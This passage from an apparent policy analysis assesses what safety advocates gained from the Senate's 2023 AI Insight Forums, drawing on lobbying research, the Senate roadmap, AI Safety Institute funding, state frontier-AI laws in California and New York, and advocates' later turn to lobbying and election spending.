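Bengio, Russell, Bourgon and Haven all asked in writing for mandatory testing. In a clause of their advisory roadmap, the senators asked committees only to work out when such a requirement would be justified. Congress has not passed one since, and the federal testing scheme of 2026 is formally voluntary.

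Even the clause might have appeared without the eighth forum. Before any forum met, Blumenthal and Hawley had included pre-deployment testing in their licensing framework. President Biden's executive order had made safety tests a federal concern by the end of October 2023, and guests at the fourth forum had also suggested testing high-impact systems before deployment.

The wording suggests that the safety advocates had slightly more influence. The guests at the fourth forum discussed uses of AI such as lending and housing, while the clause covers "AI models" in general. The Senate AI Working Group also put the clause in a section that opens by crediting what experts had told the forums about the risks of different AI systems. So the eighth forum may have helped turn a general idea about testing into one about models. But Kaplan and Mądry also described testing models for dangerous capabilities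 at the eighth forum, which their companies already did or planned to do. The text doesn't show whether the senators took the idea from the people who wanted a law or from the companies that did not ask for one.

### Money for the AI Safety Institute

Bourgon wanted companies to report their test results to the institute, which would need staff to handle them, and Ng asked Congress to fund work on AI risk at NIST, the institute's parent agency. The senators named the institute in their list of things to fund. Congress has twice provided up to $10 million for it, for 2024 and for 2026. On the first three questions, the funding request did much better than mandatory testing.

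The order of events makes the fourth question difficult. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, and the eighth forum met on 6 December. Early in 2024, three of the forum's four hosts, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, signed a letter with Cantwell asking appropriators for the institute's first funding. Congress granted it before the roadmap came out, so the roadmap cannot have caused the grant. The forum might have contributed, since the letter came soon after it.

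A simpler explanation, however, is that the institute was a new government body that needed a budget, and Cantwell, whose committee oversaw it, had her own reasons to ask for one. The four senators spoke of "immense possibilities" as well as risks in their joint statement, reported by the Senate Commerce Committee. A senator could want the institute for its work on technical standards without accepting anything Bengio had said about loss of control.

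The institute, by then renamed CAISI, may also have kept its money in 2026 because appropriators were protecting NIST as a whole. The Trump administration had proposed deep cuts to NIST, and Congress rejected them. Doubleday reports in *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* that negotiators agreed on $1.25 billion for the agency's research and services, over $542 million more than the White House had requested.

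Supporters had asked for much more. In a letter to the appropriations committees, published by Public Knowledge (2025), a coalition urged Congress to grant NIST's request for an extra $47.7 million, partly to run the institute. U.S. House members requesting the following year's money argued that NIST's work on AI was "critically important to maintaining the United States' edge". That argument might persuade a colleague with no interest in catastrophic risk.

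The forum probably did little to win the institute's money, but it may have helped somewhat with the clause on testing. The larger difference between the two requests is that few people objected to a small budget for a voluntary testing body, which even OpenAI and Microsoft supported, whereas a testing requirement had organised opponents. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that opposition mattered more than whether a guest had asked the senators in person.

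### What research on lobbying suggests

Political scientists have long noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, proposed that lobbyists do this to help their allies get more done. Legislators care about more issues than they have time for, and a lobbyist who specialises in one issue can save a friendly legislator time and effort by supplying research, drafting a speech or counting likely votes.

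They compared this help to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient also spends something on the same purpose. A lobbyist's idea for an amendment is useless unless someone in the legislator's office sets aside other work to develop it. This kind of lobbying makes allies more active but doesn't convert opponents. Their account also explains why legislators welcome experts who have no votes or donations to offer, such as Bengio and Russell.

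Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to try to persuade a legislator who has weak views when a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. No vote on frontier AI was coming in December 2023, so their theory would predict that the eighth forum changed few minds, though it might have helped senators who were already worried. The theory would also predict that an ally who controls a committee's agenda is worth more than an ordinary senator, so Cantwell would have been more useful to help than most of the senators who attended the forums.

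The theory fits the forums only loosely. Lobbyists choose whom to help and keep coming back, whereas the forum guests spoke for a few minutes alongside their opponents and then left. The fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded in three of the four senators' offices fit it better, because they supplied labour every working day. If Hall and Deardorff are right that extra staff help a senator do more of what the senator already wanted to do, it is unsurprising that those senators did not endorse licensing.

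Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, measured how money affects who gets a meeting. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group called CREDO Action asked 191 U.S. representatives, all from one party, to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly picked one in each set to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The others received the same email, but with the visitors described as "local constituents". The table shows who agreed to meet them.

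| Who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, down to legislative director | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether the visitors got a meeting, but a large difference to how senior a person they met. A member or chief of staff met 8 of the 64 groups of declared donors, compared with 3 of the 127 groups of constituents. These numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide.

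The forum guests had extraordinary access by this standard. Only five of the 64 groups of donors met their representative, though they had asked for just thirty minutes. But the experiment could not show what a meeting achieves. Nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups of offices, and several of their offices had never answered the emails. The experiment also does not show that money bought seats at the forums, because the senators chose guests for their expertise or position, and many guests were not seeking a meeting as donors.

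Companies can also influence policy before they ask for anything, by shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. This is called agenda-setting. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, between the last forum and the roadmap. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for industry to influence policy, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. One method of agenda-setting was to argue that any regulation would let China win. Another was to publish voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, which then became the starting point for discussions of the law.

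The roadmap contains signs of industry influence. The senators put innovation in the title, relied on "industry standards" for testing, and preferred a regime based on capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. A test of influence that looks for requests made at the forums would miss these signs, because no company needed to ask for these things there.

Safety advocates also succeeded in influencing the agenda. Schumer put doomsday scenarios on his list of forum subjects in June 2023, soon after the pause letter and the extinction statement. The public campaign that spring may have done more to get senators to discuss catastrophic risk than anything the advocates said at the forums.

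The interviews record what informed people believed but do not measure how much influence anyone had. The interviewer also showed the experts a list of possible mechanisms, which may have affected their answers. At least one detail is wrong. Wei and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first forum, but the roadmap also lists two each for Google, Meta and Palantir. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, in the sense of bending it against the public interest. Birhane, Angius and colleagues were more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), which counted 249 instances of companies using methods associated with capture and urged policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency.

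### What the advocates may have gained

Schumer's June 2023 framework had no heading for catastrophic risk. Eleven months later, he and three colleagues asked committees to study AGI, testing before release, chip security and the most dangerous models. The senators' language had become more specific, but the forums were one of several things that happened in between, so they can't be credited with all of the change.

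That language later helped advocates, since a subject is easier to raise with a committee once four senators from both parties have listed it. The Future of Life Institute also took up the senators' preference for rules based on capabilities and asked for a "capabilities-based oversight framework" that included licensing. It could present licensing as a way to carry out the roadmap, although the senators had never suggested it.

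The forums may also have led to working relationships with Senate staff, who write most of the text of bills. These relationships could be the most valuable gain if Hall and Deardorff are right about how lobbying works. But there is no public evidence that a guest became a regular adviser to a Senate office because of the forum.

The written statements are a more certain gain. Anyone can now see what Bengio wanted the law to require, and that OpenAI made no request to Congress in its statement.

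The best reply is that an ordinary hearing would have produced most of this. Witnesses at a Senate hearing also submit statements, and a public transcript shows which senators pressed them and on what. Senators also gave up little by allowing a mention in the roadmap. A senator who opposed licensing could agree to let a committee study it, knowing that the committee might never do so. The increase in detail gave the advocates arguments to use later, but no commitment from anyone.

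### What the process may have cost

Nearly eleven months passed between Schumer's speech and the roadmap, leaving less than eight before the Congress ended. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* said the roadmap, the result of months of closed meetings, contained "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". If committees or other senators waited for the working group to finish, the forums used up much of the time Congress had to act. This was the substance of the AI Now Institute's charge that the forums were a stalling tactic.

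The forums may also have made the roadmap look better supported than it was. The senators wrote that more than 150 experts had taken part and that the roadmap identified "areas of consensus". The roadmap lists Bourgon, Russell and Bengio as participants but endorses none of the binding rules they asked for. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the leading safety advocates had helped shape a document they might have found very disappointing.

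The time spent on the forums probably did not prevent a licensing law, since such a bill had little chance in a divided Congress. Nobody has shown that a committee chair delayed a frontier bill because of the forums. The delay may have mattered more for the modest bills that the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024. Those ran out of time that December, and an earlier start might have helped them.

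The advocates had little to gain by withholding their names and staying away. The senators would have held the eighth forum without them, and Casado and Ng would have had more of the two hours. The appendix also links to the advocates' statements, which put on record that they asked for much more. An individual guest had only to write a paper of up to five pages and travel to Washington. Attending would have done the advocates serious harm only if they had treated the invitation as a commitment and neglected other work, and the Future of Life Institute and Bourgon's institute both went on making proposals elsewhere.

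### Binding rules by other routes

States enacted the first American laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and must report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

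New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When large companies release a new model, they will have to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and their plans must explain how they use outside evaluators. This is closer to mandatory testing than anything Congress has passed. Companies that break the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

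Neither law lets a regulator stop a release because a model is too dangerous. New York came close with the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as Bengio and Russell had wanted. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, Hochul proposed replacing most of it with California's text, and negotiators dropped the ban. They also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

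State advocates had more favorable politics and timing, so their success cannot be credited to better methods alone. Democrats controlled both legislatures and both governorships, and neither state has the Senate's 60-vote requirement. The state laws also came more than a year after the roadmap, when the largest developers had already written their own safety plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for New York's law. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may like rules that codify what they already do, because their competitors then have to bear the same costs.

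California's governor also consulted experts. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of researchers for advice. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in the bill that became law three months later. So asking experts for a report does not have to replace legislating. Wiener had a bill under way that could include the advice, whereas the four senators gave their advice to committees that had no frontier bill of their own.

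Advocates also won a vote in the Senate. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, organised petitions, collected statements from national figures and held a press conference with state lawmakers. Many state officials and child-safety groups also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

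This was much closer to the conditions under which Hall and Deardorff expect persuasion to work. The vote was specific and public, its outcome had been in doubt until shortly beforehand, and many senators had no settled view on AI. But unlike with the roadmap, the advocates only had to stop something, which is usually easier in Congress than passing a law, and Republicans who cared little about AI could object to Washington overruling their states. There was also less agreement than the margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

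The vote imposed no duties on companies, but it left states free to impose them. That freedom is not secure, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

### How advocates changed course

The Center for AI Policy had never been a forum guest, and it concluded that safety advocates needed to lobby more themselves. Its director, Green-Lowe, set out the argument in a series of posts in 2025. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that the main problem was AI developers' bad incentives. He thought researchers already understood these fairly well, but that overturning them would take political effort. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and called this ratio backwards. He argued that good policy ideas have almost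 no chance unless somebody promotes them, and that most of the research was too abstract to help in a political fight.

The roadmap gives this some support. By May 2024 Congress had several detailed proposals for frontier rules, so a shortage of ideas did not stop it from acting. But Green-Lowe was raising money for an advocacy group, and the ratio does not show what more advocates would have achieved. His own group lobbied Congress directly and did not get the law it wanted.

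In *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, Green-Lowe reported that the Center for AI Policy's traditional donors had turned it down and that it would close within 30 days without new funding. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. The money did not come, and the group shut down. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* suggests that funders prefer research because a failed research project usually wastes only effort, while failed advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in bad rules. The post nevertheless argues that donors should accept this risk if powerful AI could arrive within five years.

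Bourgon's institute, MIRI, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of the technical research for which it was known. This was four months before the roadmap, so the roadmap cannot explain the change. MIRI had already given a reason in its statement to the Senate, where Bourgon wrote that humanity was nowhere near a solution to alignment. If technical work could not succeed in time, the remaining option was to persuade people to stop developing advanced AI. In September 2025 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

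Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. It also argued that hedged demands, such as asking company heads to pause if all the others do, would rally a limited number of people. The 2025 Senate vote is some evidence for this view, since the winning side included many people with no particular interest in superintelligence.

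Other advocates began spending on elections. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, formed Public First Action in 2025 to support AI safeguards and oppose federal limits on state laws. By October 2026 it had spent about $24 million on that year's elections, backing candidates from both parties. It spent the most, about $13 million, supporting Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. It also spent $3.5 million on Wiener, who was running for Congress in California.

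Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million. Leading the Future, a rival network that opposes strict AI rules, had started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Safety advocates also had industry money, since $20 million of Public First Action's funds came from Anthropic. The company later said its donation could not pay for election advertisements.

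In 2023, before the roadmap existed, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Carson and Stewart formed their group after Leading the Future appeared, so industry's election spending explains their decision better than anything in the roadmap.
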